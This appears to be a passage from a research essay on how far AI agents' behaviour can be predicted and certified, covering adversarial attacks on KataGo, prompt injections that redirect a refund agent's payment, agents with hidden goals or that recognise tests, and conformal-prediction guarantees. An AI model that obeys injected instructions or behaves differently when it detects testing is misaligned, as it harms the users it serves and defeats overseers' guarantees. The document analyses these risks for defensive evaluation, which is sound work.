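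A match in July 2026 indicates how strong KataGo is against ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points with solid play that kept the position small. He won the third by 11.5 points in a game without much fighting, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

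The best player in the world apparently needs a handicap of about two stones to compete with KataGo, though three games are too few for a precise estimate. The expert who used the loop attack could give an older KataGo bot nine stones and still win. Nobody would have predicted this from measurements of ordinary playing strength.

### How much access an attacker needs

Wang and colleagues' attacker arguably had help that real opponents seldom get. It played a frozen victim without a time limit and used the victim's own network when choosing its moves. An opponent who meets a program for the first time can do neither, so the old forecast may still hold for a program whose owner keeps it private and updates it often.

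The researchers tested this by playing the attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The drop from over 95 per cent supports the reply, since most of the attacker's success was specific to its original victim. But a player who loses to amateurs should win almost no games against these programs, so even 3.5 per cent is a sign that they share the weakness.

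The human results count more strongly against the reply. The expert who beat the KataGo bot had no access to its network, and also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used loop attacks to beat ELF OpenGo and FineArt, a private program made by Tencent. Discovering the weakness required extensive access, but only to one open program, and people could then exploit the weakness in programs they had never examined. Keeping a program private therefore protects it only from weaknesses it doesn't share with an open one.

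### The same opponent for a language agent

For a language agent, the corresponding opponent is someone who writes text for the agent to read. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. A refund agent might query a courier and get back a message with instructions to pay a different account. The agent's average performance with ordinary couriers does not include cases like this one.

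*AutoDojo* (2026) presents an automated attacker that keeps rewriting the injected text until it gets past the current defence. If the defender trains a detector on these texts, the attacker runs the same process against the new detector. The same thing happened to the patched KataGo networks, and *AutoDojo* likewise concludes that the attacker "always moves last".

Training against an attacker helps language models resist attacks, as it helped KataGo. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a defending model together with an attacking model that wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. Four attack methods succeeded 45 to 62 per cent of the time against the original model and 7 to 25 per cent of the time against the trained one. One of the four was the attacker used in training, which succeeded against the trained model 11 per cent of the time. The experience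 with Go suggests that a new attacker trained against the finished model could well do better.

Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In other ways, Go should have been an easy case for the defender. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the victim is built to play against an opponent. An AI agent, by contrast, reads almost any text, most of it from people who mean no harm.

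CaMeL and ROPE, the defences that held up best in *AutoDojo*, restrict where each argument of a tool call may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Under such a rule, a refund agent could take the account number only from the customer's order, so nothing in the courier's message could change it. The prediction that the money will go to the customer's account would then rest on this restriction rather than on the agent's record against past attackers.

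## A medical agent in a new setting: what past behaviour can rule out

A restriction on tool calls works whatever the agent is trying to do. Without one, an observer may still be able to reason from the agent's aim, as the passenger on the way to the airport does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far such reasoning goes in an environment where nobody has observed the agent. They found that past behaviour can rule out some actions there without determining which of the others the agent will take.

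The running example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails. Blood pressure, Z, also affects the outcome and has two levels, 0 and 1. In training, blood pressure varied naturally. A hospital now wants to use the agent for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1, and to know which treatment the agent will choose.

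The observer knows that the agent picks whichever treatment it expects to succeed most often. The observer also assumes that the agent is *grounded* in the training environment, meaning that its beliefs about what each treatment does there are correct. For the new patients, the agent has to extrapolate from its world model, its picture of what causes what. The observer cannot see this model, and so cannot work out what the agent believes about the new patients from grounding alone.

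The *preference gap* between two treatments is the success rate that the agent expects from the first in the new environment, minus the rate it expects from the second. The observer can't measure the gap, but can calculate the lowest value it could take under any world model that fits the training data. If this value is above zero, the agent must prefer the first treatment, and the observer can exclude the second. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can exclude at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can exclude all but one. The actions that remain form a property envelope.

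### Five kinds of patient

The example has five equally common kinds of patient. The observer cannot tell them apart and sees only how often each outcome occurs at each blood pressure.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure in training | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z = 1 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 2 | Z = 0 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 3 | Z = 0 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 4 | Z = 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
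| 5 | Z = 0 | Fails | Fails |

The second drug changes nothing for kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at 1. For the other three kinds, the training data do not show how either treatment would work once the drug has changed their blood pressure.

One possible agent believes that treatment 0 would then succeed for all three kinds and treatment 1 for none. It expects success rates of 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1, so treatment 1 has a preference gap of −0.4 over treatment 0. Another possible agent believes the reverse and expects success rates of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 1 for treatment 1, so treatment 0 has a preference gap of −0.8 over treatment 1. Both agents have entirely accurate beliefs about the training environment and would have preferred treatment 1 there. The observer doesn't know which agent is in the hospital, so can't rule out either treatment.

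### When the observer can exclude an action

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives the general condition. It takes a simple form when the outcome is success or failure and the agent sees no other information about the patient before choosing. For two actions a and b, and a new setting that fixes Z at the value z, the lowest possible preference gap of a over b is

P_a(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_b(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1

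The first term is the share of all training cases under action a in which the condition z already held and a succeeded. The second is the share of all cases under b in which z held and b failed. Subtracting 1 amounts to assuming the worst about every case without z, namely that a would fail and b would succeed. The observer can exclude b if the result is above zero for some alternative a.

For the five kinds of patient, treatment 1 succeeded with Z = 1 in 0.4 of cases, and treatment 0 failed with Z = 1 in 0.2, so the result is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. With the treatments swapped, it is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever the formula excludes nothing, some world model fits all the data and leads the agent to choose b, so no other analysis of the same data could rule out b.

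Suppose instead that Z was already 1 in 90 per cent of training cases. Treatment 1 succeeded with Z = 1 in 0.8 of all cases, and treatment 0 failed with Z = 1 in 0.6. The lowest possible gap is then 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, which is above zero, so the observer can exclude treatment 0. Treatment 0 succeeded with Z = 1 in the other 0.3 of cases, so treatment 1 leads by 0.5, and the 10 per cent of cases where Z was not 1 can reduce that lead by at most 0.1. Because there are only two treatments, excluding one also makes the agent strongly predictable.

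The formula also shows how familiar the new setting has to be. If the treatment does not affect blood pressure, neither of the first two terms can exceed the share of training cases in which the condition held, so their sum can exceed 1 only if the condition held more than half the time. In the original example it held 40 per cent of the time, so no pattern of successes and failures could have excluded a treatment. The method is therefore suited to settings where a familiar condition becomes universal. It is no help with a condition that never occurred in training, for which the formula gives −1, the same as with no data at all.

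Data from a second environment can tighten the bound. Suppose the new hospital fixes both blood pressure and diet, and the observer has data from a clinic that already fixes diet. The hospital then differs from the clinic only in fixing blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such data never loosens the bound, provided the agent is grounded in the second environment too.

The formula uses the outcomes of both treatments, not how often the agent chose each one. The agent must therefore sometimes have tried the treatment it considered worse, perhaps while exploring in training. A clinical trial on the same patients would supply the same figures. The "behaviour" in this method is mainly the results of actions, and the agent's psychology is represented by the two assumptions about its aim and its beliefs.

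### Vague changes, fairness and harm

The hospital in the example knows exactly what the second drug does. Theorem 3 instead covers an agent that learns only that something about blood pressure is different in the new setting. For such an agent, the preference gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, whatever the training data, so the observer can never rule anything out.

Some information about the new patients can restore part of the prediction. Bellot and colleagues consider an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have Z = 1, compared with 40 per cent in training. For patients with Z = 1, the lower bounds are −0.55 and −1, so both treatments remain possible. In the contrasting case, where the condition was common in training, the same formula gives 0.33 for this kind of population, and the observer can still exclude treatment 0 for these patients.

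Theorem 5 concerns the agent's beliefs about fairness. Under the definition used, an agent considers a decision fair if it expects that the person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to another group. If the success rate in the person's own group is 0.7, the difference the agent expects could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so no record of behaviour can show that an agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly fair.

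Harm is easier to bound. Here it means the share of patients for whom the chosen treatment fails and the other would have succeeded. Bellot and colleagues' printed formula for harm must contain an error, because it gives a harm of 1 when both treatments always succeed. The standard bounds on the probability that two events both occur put the harm of choosing treatment 1 for the original five kinds of patient between 0 and 0.4.

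### Mistaken beliefs and hidden goals

Real agents have somewhat inaccurate beliefs. Bellot and colleagues allowed the agent's probability for any event in training to be wrong by up to 0.1, and the two lower bounds fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They estimated the new bounds by random sampling, which tends to miss the extremes. Subtracting 0.1 from each term that can fall gives −0.6 and −0.9. In the contrasting case, the bound drops from 0.4 to 0.2, so the observer can still exclude treatment 0.

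An agent may also fail to choose the better of two nearly equal actions. The observer can allow for this by requiring the gap to exceed some margin instead of zero. A gap of at least 0.2 would be enough for an agent that reliably notices differences of 0.15.

A hidden goal weakens the bounds more. Suppose the agent learned its own notion of recovery in training and pursues that instead of the measured outcome. Bellot and colleagues assume that when the measured outcome is a success, the agent also counts it as a success with probability at least 0.9. The lower bounds for the original example become 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

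Under this assumption the observer can never exclude an action, however good the data, because 0.9 times a probability minus 1 is always negative. Even the contrasting case gives 0.9 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.28. The agent might count the failures as successes too, and then it would have no reason to avoid treatment 0. If the observer also knows that the agent counts at least 90 per cent of measured failures as failures, the bound becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.26, and treatment 0 is excluded again. The observer can therefore still make predictions about an agent with a proxy goal if the observer knows how the agent counts failures as well as successes.

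### Whose goal is it?

It is hard to know how a language agent's goal treats any given outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals. People can usually guess an animal's drives well enough to infer its beliefs from its behaviour, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both in doubt. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that competent behaviour reveals an agent's world model if the observer knows the agent's goal, but that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world model.

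A year later, Everitt and Richens took up this problem with Friedl, Ward and other colleagues. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, an agent that predicts correctness earns the same reward as one that predicts the engineer's opinion. The two agents differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce either one. They note that the earlier paper dealt only with proxy goals that are statistically related to the measured one. Their result requires only that two goals lead to the same choices in training, even if they rate the outcomes differently.

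An observer could try to learn the goal by questioning the model. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 24 personas with different priorities and compared their answers on 15 standard preference tests with their play in three games about shared resources. Preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict play. Models of behaviour fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others, so an observer is probably better off estimating goals from decisions similar to the ones to be predicted.

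Even a well-estimated goal may not determine the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a maze with a key and a locked door. They inferred from some of its moves how much it valued each position, then used these values to predict its other moves. The predictions were right 45 per cent of the time, with four moves to choose from. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, a kind of mistake that a margin for near-ties does not cover.

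### When competence helps

A more capable agent should fit the assumptions better, since it has more accurate beliefs and chooses more reliably among its options. A proof described in *Math for AI safety* supports the point about beliefs. It shows that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that the possible error shrinks as the goals get longer. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical steps, so an observer might be justified in assuming grounding only for those steps.

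Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that capability makes language models more predictable in this way. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks, including deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. For every case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest.

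For the most capable models, these predictions had a concordance index between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They remained accurate for tasks and ways of stating the payoffs that were not used in the fitting. The weaker models were much less predictable, and often changed their decisions when the same payoffs were presented as a bet. Asking a capable model for its probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance, so an observer may not need to infer beliefs from behaviour.

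Other studies find no such trend. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared 16 models and found no link between a model's size and the coherence of its preferences. Some small models were about as coherent as a version of GPT-5.4. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into consistent and erratic ones, and reports that in a synthetic environment, erratic errors came to dominate as models grew. The erratic share can rise even while erratic errors become rarer, if consistent errors decline faster.

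These results can be reconciled with Smolin and Wilder's because the two studies measured different things. Many of the decisions in the screening task came with stated payoffs, which gave the models a goal to apply, whereas *Incoherent Values?* measured the models' own preferences. Greater capability seems to improve how well a model pursues a goal it has been given more than it makes the model's own preferences coherent. Training can also directly improve how well a model pursues a given goal. Yamin and Fernandes (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, taught models to choose the action with the highest expected utility given their own beliefs, and in many situations the skill carried over to new domains.

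Competence therefore helps when the observer already knows the goal. When the goal is hidden, a competent agent may behave well because doing so serves some other end, and it may be able to tell when someone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests cannot then single out one explanation of the agent's behaviour. Theorem 1 leads to the same result because the condition "nobody is testing the agent" never held in the test data, so the lower bound is −1 and the observer can exclude nothing.

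The observer gets this answer right only because the list of variables includes "being tested". Without it, the tests would look like ordinary cases, and the formula might rule out an action that the agent later takes. The medical example has three variables, and the hospital knows which one it is changing. The refund agent reads free text, where the difference that matters might be a missing date or an instruction hidden in a courier's message. If the observer knows only that the messages will be different, the situation is close to that of Theorem 3.

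Bellot and colleagues also warn that their bounds may be unreliable where an agent's actions affect what it sees next, as the refund agent's do. Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions. The method is most promising for a narrow decision that recurs often, such as whether to pay a refund or pass the case to a person, when the operator has stated the payoffs and only a few facts are relevant. Even then, the formula assumes that the training probabilities are exact, so an operator working from a few hundred cases would have to subtract a further margin for sampling error.

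## A language model certified at 94.6 per cent: conformal prediction

An operator with a few hundred labelled cases can also get a bound without knowing anything about an agent's goal or beliefs. Conformal prediction turns any predictor's output into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90 per cent of the time. This set is a property envelope, and its coverage is the long-run share of cases in which it contains the right answer. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book.

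### The 90th of 99 scores

The usual version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled cases that the predictor was not trained on. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort customers' messages into types such as refund, exchange and complaint. Staff have sorted 99 messages by hand, and the shop will accept an error rate of 10 per cent, so n = 99 and α = 0.1.

1. Give each of the 99 messages a score that is higher the worse the model did. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right type.
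2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Say the 90th score is 0.83.
4. For a new message, output every type that scores no higher than 0.83, which means every type to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.17.

If the model gives a new message 0.55 for refund, 0.25 for exchange and 0.12 for complaint, the set contains refund and exchange.

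The proof adds the unknown score of the new message's right type to the 99 old scores, making 100. Exchangeability is the assumption that shuffling the old cases and the new one wouldn't change their joint probability. If it holds, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 lowest with probability 90/100. When it is, it can't be higher than the 90th lowest of the 99 old scores, so the right type is in the set. For other values of n and α, the probability is at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α. Ties between scores can only increase coverage.

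*T-Lens* (2026) applies the same argument to a program that blocks doubtful tool calls, to limit how often it blocks a call the agent needed. With 99 needed calls for calibration and α = 0.1, the program blocks the next needed call only if that call's score is among the ten highest of the 100.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is or how it works. A poor model produces larger sets, but the coverage guarantee is the same. The number of cases matters, because α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 99 cases, the shop can't get an error rate below 1 per cent, since that would require a score at rank 100.

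The 90 per cent is an average over all kinds of message. If four fifths of the messages are routine and the sets cover 97 per cent of those, the sets could cover only 62 per cent of the rest and still average 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90. The shop can calibrate each kind separately if it can tell the kinds apart in advance and has enough labelled cases of each. But no method can guarantee 90 per cent for every individual message without further assumptions.

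The 90 per cent figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. A different 99 messages would have given a different threshold, and the true coverage of any one threshold typically differs from 90 per cent by about three points.

### Losses other than a missed answer

A set either contains the right answer or misses it, but many failures come in degrees. An agent might fill in ten fields of a form and get two wrong. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only grow as a threshold λ becomes more permissive. The operator chooses the most permissive λ for which

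(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The added 1 treats the next case as a complete failure. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the calibration losses may therefore add up to 9 at most.

The expected loss on the next case is then no more than α. An operator who already knew the loss on the new case could choose the most permissive λ at which all 100 losses average 0.1 or less. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new case would equal that on any of the others, so it too would be 0.1 or less. The real operator assumes the worst about the new case, so the chosen λ is no more permissive and the loss is no higher. If the loss is 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. *CORA* (2026) uses risk control for agents that operate a mobile phone, with the rate of harmful actions as the loss.

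### GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics

A language model can write any text, so there is no fixed list of answers to score, and outsiders often can't see its probabilities. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, avoided both problems by asking the model each question ten times. The method merges answers that mean the same, such as "42" and "42.0", and ranks the distinct answers by how often they occur. The score of a calibration question is the rank of the first acceptable answer. Suppose the model answers 42 eight times and 40 twice. The score is 1 if 42 is right and 2 if 40 is right. If none of the answers is acceptable, the score is one more than the number of distinct answers, a final rank that stands for "none of these".

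One test used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with 500 problems for calibration and 500 for testing. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st-lowest calibration score. GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was right on 474 of the calibration problems, so that score was 1, and the prediction set contained only the most frequent answer. That answer was right on 95.6 per cent of the test problems.

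Mouzouni then defines the *reliability level* as the highest confidence level at which the most frequent answer is enough by itself. For GPT-4.1, it is 474/501, or 94.6 per cent.

The 94.6 per cent is an estimate of how often the most frequent of ten answers is right, on problems drawn in the same way as the 500. It isn't a guaranteed minimum. Mouzouni calculates that the reliability level from a single calibration set is too high about 40 to 47 per cent of the time, and gives 92.9 per cent as a lower bound with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 474 by 500 gives nearly the same estimate, 94.8 per cent. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee for prediction sets at a level chosen in advance.

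The figure doesn't apply to any particular problem, or to the harder problems as a group. A user who asks only once gets a single sample, and single samples were right on 93.6 per cent of the test problems. The figure also applies only to one model with one set of settings. When Mouzouni limited GPT-5 mini to 512 tokens (short pieces of text) for its reasoning and answer combined, it did worse than GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks. Agreement among samples also doesn't prove that an answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to be the most common.

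On harder tasks, the sets were less informative. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, GPT-4.1 had a reliability level of 83.4 per cent, so the threshold at α = 0.1 rose to 2. The sets contained the right answer only 83.8 per cent of the time, because on many questions the model never produced it. The guarantee still holds in a weaker form. A set counts as a success if it contains the right answer, or if the model never produced the right answer and the set includes "none of these". The success rate by that standard was 98 per cent. But with a threshold of 2, "none of these" appears whenever all ten samples agree, and 88.6 per cent of the sets included it, which is too many for the warning to help anyone decide which answers to check.

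A set containing all four options of a multiple-choice question has perfect coverage but is useless. A coverage figure therefore means little without the size of the sets or the share of cases in which the system declines to answer.

### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Allen Ren and colleagues brought conformal prediction to language-model planners in 2023 with KnowNo, a robot planner. When the prediction set for the robot's next action contains more than one option, the robot asks a person for help.

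Errors build up over a long run. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all fifty steps of a run right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the errors are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 50 per cent, when no two errors fall in the same run, to 99 per cent, when they all fall in the same 1 per cent of runs.

To guarantee 90 per cent coverage for the whole run, however the errors at different steps are related, the operator would have to limit the error rate at each step to 0.2 per cent. That takes at least 499 labelled cases for every step. Treating the whole trajectory as one case is simpler. The guarantee then holds however the steps within a trajectory depend on each other, as long as the trajectories are exchangeable.

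Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, do this for agents that look up documents and call tools. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, for example from a program that checks whether a document supports the answer. The method combines the scores into

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

so three steps with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.32. The agent's answer goes out if S is below a threshold. Otherwise the system intervenes, for instance by searching again or passing the case to a person. Conformal risk control sets the threshold, with a loss of 1 when the system accepts a run that failed at any step. S doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because the threshold comes from how calibration runs with similar scores turned out.

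Opoku and Banahene tested the method on an agent that answered questions from public text passages. The agent used deterministic tools and no commercial language model. Halfway through the test, they made the documents harder to find and the tasks more dependent on tools. The target was a loss of 0.08.

| What the method calibrates | Loss after the change | Runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
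| Final answer only | 0.355 | 56.4% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 0.229 | not stated in the text |
| Whole run, adjusted for the change | 0.055 | 86.4% |

Only the full method, which gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones, met the target. Checking only the final answer failed to catch many runs that had gone wrong earlier, and calibrating whole runs with a fixed threshold also missed the target by a wide margin.

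The loss of 0.055 understates how often accepted runs failed, because it counts every run with an intervention as a success. The system accepted only 13.6 per cent of runs, so a loss of 0.055 over all runs means that about 40 per cent of the accepted ones had failed somewhere. The change was severe, with document searches failing in 91 per cent of tasks, but the failure rate among accepted runs is still what matters to a user who receives an answer.

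*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that can stop early. Its method, MiCP, divides the permitted error among the turns. At each turn, the agent gathers information and MiCP samples 15 answers. The agent stops if the answers agree strongly enough to meet that turn's threshold. If it doesn't stop by the last turn, the prediction set also includes "Can't Answer". With 300 calibration questions and a maximum of three turns, MiCP met its coverage target in nearly every test. In the best case, it cut the average number of turns from 3 to 1.8.

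The average size of MiCP's sets ranged from about 2 answers to 43, depending on the model and the questions. Someone who receives 43 candidate answers learns very little. Three turns is also far fewer than fifty, and dividing a 10 per cent error equally among fifty turns would again leave only 0.2 per cent for each.

### A separate limit for the account number

A limit on the average can also hide failures within a single tool call. An email from a courier may reasonably influence the wording of a refund agent's reply, but it should never determine which account receives the money. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) considers prompt injections that alter one field of a tool call. If a type of field makes up a share p of all fields, a limit of α on the overall rate allows a rate up to α/p for that type. Fields that specify a recipient or an account made up about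 12 per cent of the paper's data, so an overall limit of 1 per cent would allow attackers to control about 8 per cent of them. In one test, the overall rate was 2.9 per cent, within a limit of 10 per cent, but every attack on such a field succeeded.

Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate each type of field separately. A detector scores the value in a field by comparing it with the untrusted text and the user's own request, and the system lets the value through if the score is below the threshold for that type. With a limit of 2 per cent for recipients and accounts, attackers controlled at most 0.3 per cent of those fields on any of six language models. With a stricter limit of 1 per cent, the rate was also between 0.0 and 0.3 per cent, but the detector in that test had access to the attacker's text, which no operator would have.

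The agents completed far fewer tasks with the defence in place. They completed 35.1 per cent without it, 9.9 per cent when the system rejected suspicious calls, and 25.2 per cent when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones.

Rare fields are harder to certify because they provide few calibration examples. Passwords and similar credentials never had more than 22, so the lowest possible limit for them was 1/23, or 4.3 per cent. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with other risky fields, but the guarantee then covers only the pool's average, and the error rate for credentials alone could still be above the limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover which tool the agent chooses, or what it leaves out.

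### When later runs differ from the calibration runs

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for 1,000 exam questions split at random. It is much harder to defend for an agent at work, because the agent's actions change the situations it faces next. Treating each run as one unit deals with this dependence within a run, but not between runs. If a refund agent pays a false claim today, it will find a different balance tomorrow and may face more false claims.

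Applying the threshold also changes the runs. If the system blocks an agent's payment, the agent may try another route. Calibration runs don't show what happens then, because operators usually record them before they have a threshold. Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs, and acknowledge that these don't capture how an agent would replan after a block.

Users also adapt. If customers discover that a certain phrase gets refunds approved, more of them will use it. An attacker deliberately picks cases that defeat the system, as the Go attacker did with KataGo. Mouzouni explicitly excludes questions that somebody chooses after seeing the calibration set. Rahman and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker's account number never appears word for word in the text the agent reads, and the detector did worse than guessing. Recalibrating on such attacks brought the failure rate back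 under the limit, but only by blocking or changing 84 per cent of harmless fields.

If a language model recognises tests, the damage to a guarantee depends on how well it can tell them from real use. Rahman and colleagues give a standard result for a threshold calibrated on one distribution of cases, P, and used on another, Q:

failure rate on Q ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It also measures how well the best possible observer could identify which distribution a single case came from. If an observer is right with probability a on an equal mixture of the two, the distance is at least 2a − 1. If a model can distinguish tests from real requests 75 per cent of the time, for example, the distance is at least 0.5, and a guarantee of 1 per cent weakens to 51 per cent or more. If the model can always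 distinguish them, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and excludes nothing. A more capable model is probably better at distinguishing them, so the guarantee is likely to weaken as the capability gap grows.

The best remedy is to calibrate on a random sample of real requests and label the results afterwards, so that the agent has no difference to detect between calibration and normal use. But the agent must then start work before there is a bound. Staff could approve each payment until then, though the agent might detect that too.

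Public benchmarks have a milder version of the problem, since a model may have seen the questions in training. Mouzouni points out that this can raise the score without invalidating the guarantee, because it affects calibration and test questions equally. But the score then doesn't apply to new questions.

### Thresholds that keep adjusting

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, does without exchangeability and corrects the threshold after every case. Suppose a system acts whenever its risk score is at or below λ. The rule is

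λ_new = λ_old + γ(α − e)

where e is 1 if the system acted and failed, and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers λ by 0.009 and every other case raises it by 0.001. One failure therefore cancels out nine other cases, which keeps the long-run failure rate at or below one in ten.

This works for any sequence of cases, even one an attacker chose. The failure rate over T cases can exceed α by at most about 1/(γT), which is 0.1 after 1,000 cases and 0.01 after 10,000. A system with a target of 10 per cent could fail in 20 per cent of its first 1,000 cases and still be within this bound.

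A guarantee about the long-run average is weaker than the one it replaces. All the failures could happen in the same week or affect the same group of customers. The average includes cases in which the system declined to act, so a system that declines half its cases can fail on a fifth of the cases it acts on and still meet a target of 10 per cent. The rule also requires prompt feedback on whether each action failed, but a shop may discover a wrongly paid refund only weeks later.

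Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested both kinds of threshold under an abrupt change by calibrating on one data set and testing on another. The target was an error rate of 10 per cent among the answers given. The fixed and adaptive thresholds each missed it on 14 of 16 transfers. The adaptive rule, as Kotte prints it, makes the system answer more readily after a mistake, when it should answer less readily, so an error in the rule may partly explain the adaptive result.

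A correct rule would have had difficulty too, because it would have had to decline many questions. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share μ of all questions. To keep the share of errors among its answers down to α, it must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions, even if it would have got every declined question wrong. In Kotte's transfers, μ was between 0.40 and 0.84, so any successful method had to decline at least a third to four fifths of the questions, depending on the transfer.

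Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, aim for a stronger guarantee, one that covers the cases where the system acts and that holds at every moment, not only in the long run. Methods of this kind work like a series of bets. For each possible threshold, the system starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the error rate is below the target. If the rate is too high, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The system uses a threshold only after the stake for that threshold has reached 20. A monitor built on this principle met the target on all 16 of Kotte's transfers, and on easier data it still answered 65 to 97 per cent of the questions.

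That monitor must receive the right answer even to questions it declined. Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the answers it gives, and the cases may change in any way, no method that ever answers can provide such a guarantee.

ToolChain-CRC instead adds an allowance for the difference between current and past runs. In one test, Opoku and Banahene estimated this allowance at 0.675, against a target of 0.08, so the formal bound guaranteed almost nothing. The measured loss was only 0.003 because the system intervened in 97.7 per cent of runs.

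### Labels when the system is stronger than its judge

Calibration requires someone to decide which answers were right. GSM8K comes with an answer key, and programming benchmarks come with tests that the code must pass. When a system works on problems that its overseers can't solve, there may be no answer key, and an obvious substitute is to have another language model judge the answers.

Mouzouni tried GPT-4.1 as a judge without giving it the right answers, and it approved between 38 and 94 per cent of the wrong ones. On MMLU, it was least useful for the strongest model. It approved 38 per cent of the wrong answers from GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model in the family, 62 per cent of those from GPT-4.1-mini, and 86 per cent of its own. This may be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, or because GPT-4.1 has the same misconceptions when it judges as when it answers. These figures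 can't separate the two explanations.

Calibration does not correct such errors. On a set of programming problems, the judge approved 91.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's first answers, but only 64.6 per cent passed the tests. An operator who used the judge's verdicts as labels would have certified the model at around 91 per cent, even with the mathematics done correctly. Collecting more cases would only have made the wrong figure more precise. Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't help much either. On a film-recommendation benchmark, a majority vote over up to 20 calls changed the approval rate from 73.6 to 72.8 per cent. GPT-4.1's highest reliability level, 96.8 per cent on a set of questions about common misconceptions, is also based on a judge's verdicts, and the judge was GPT-4.1 itself.

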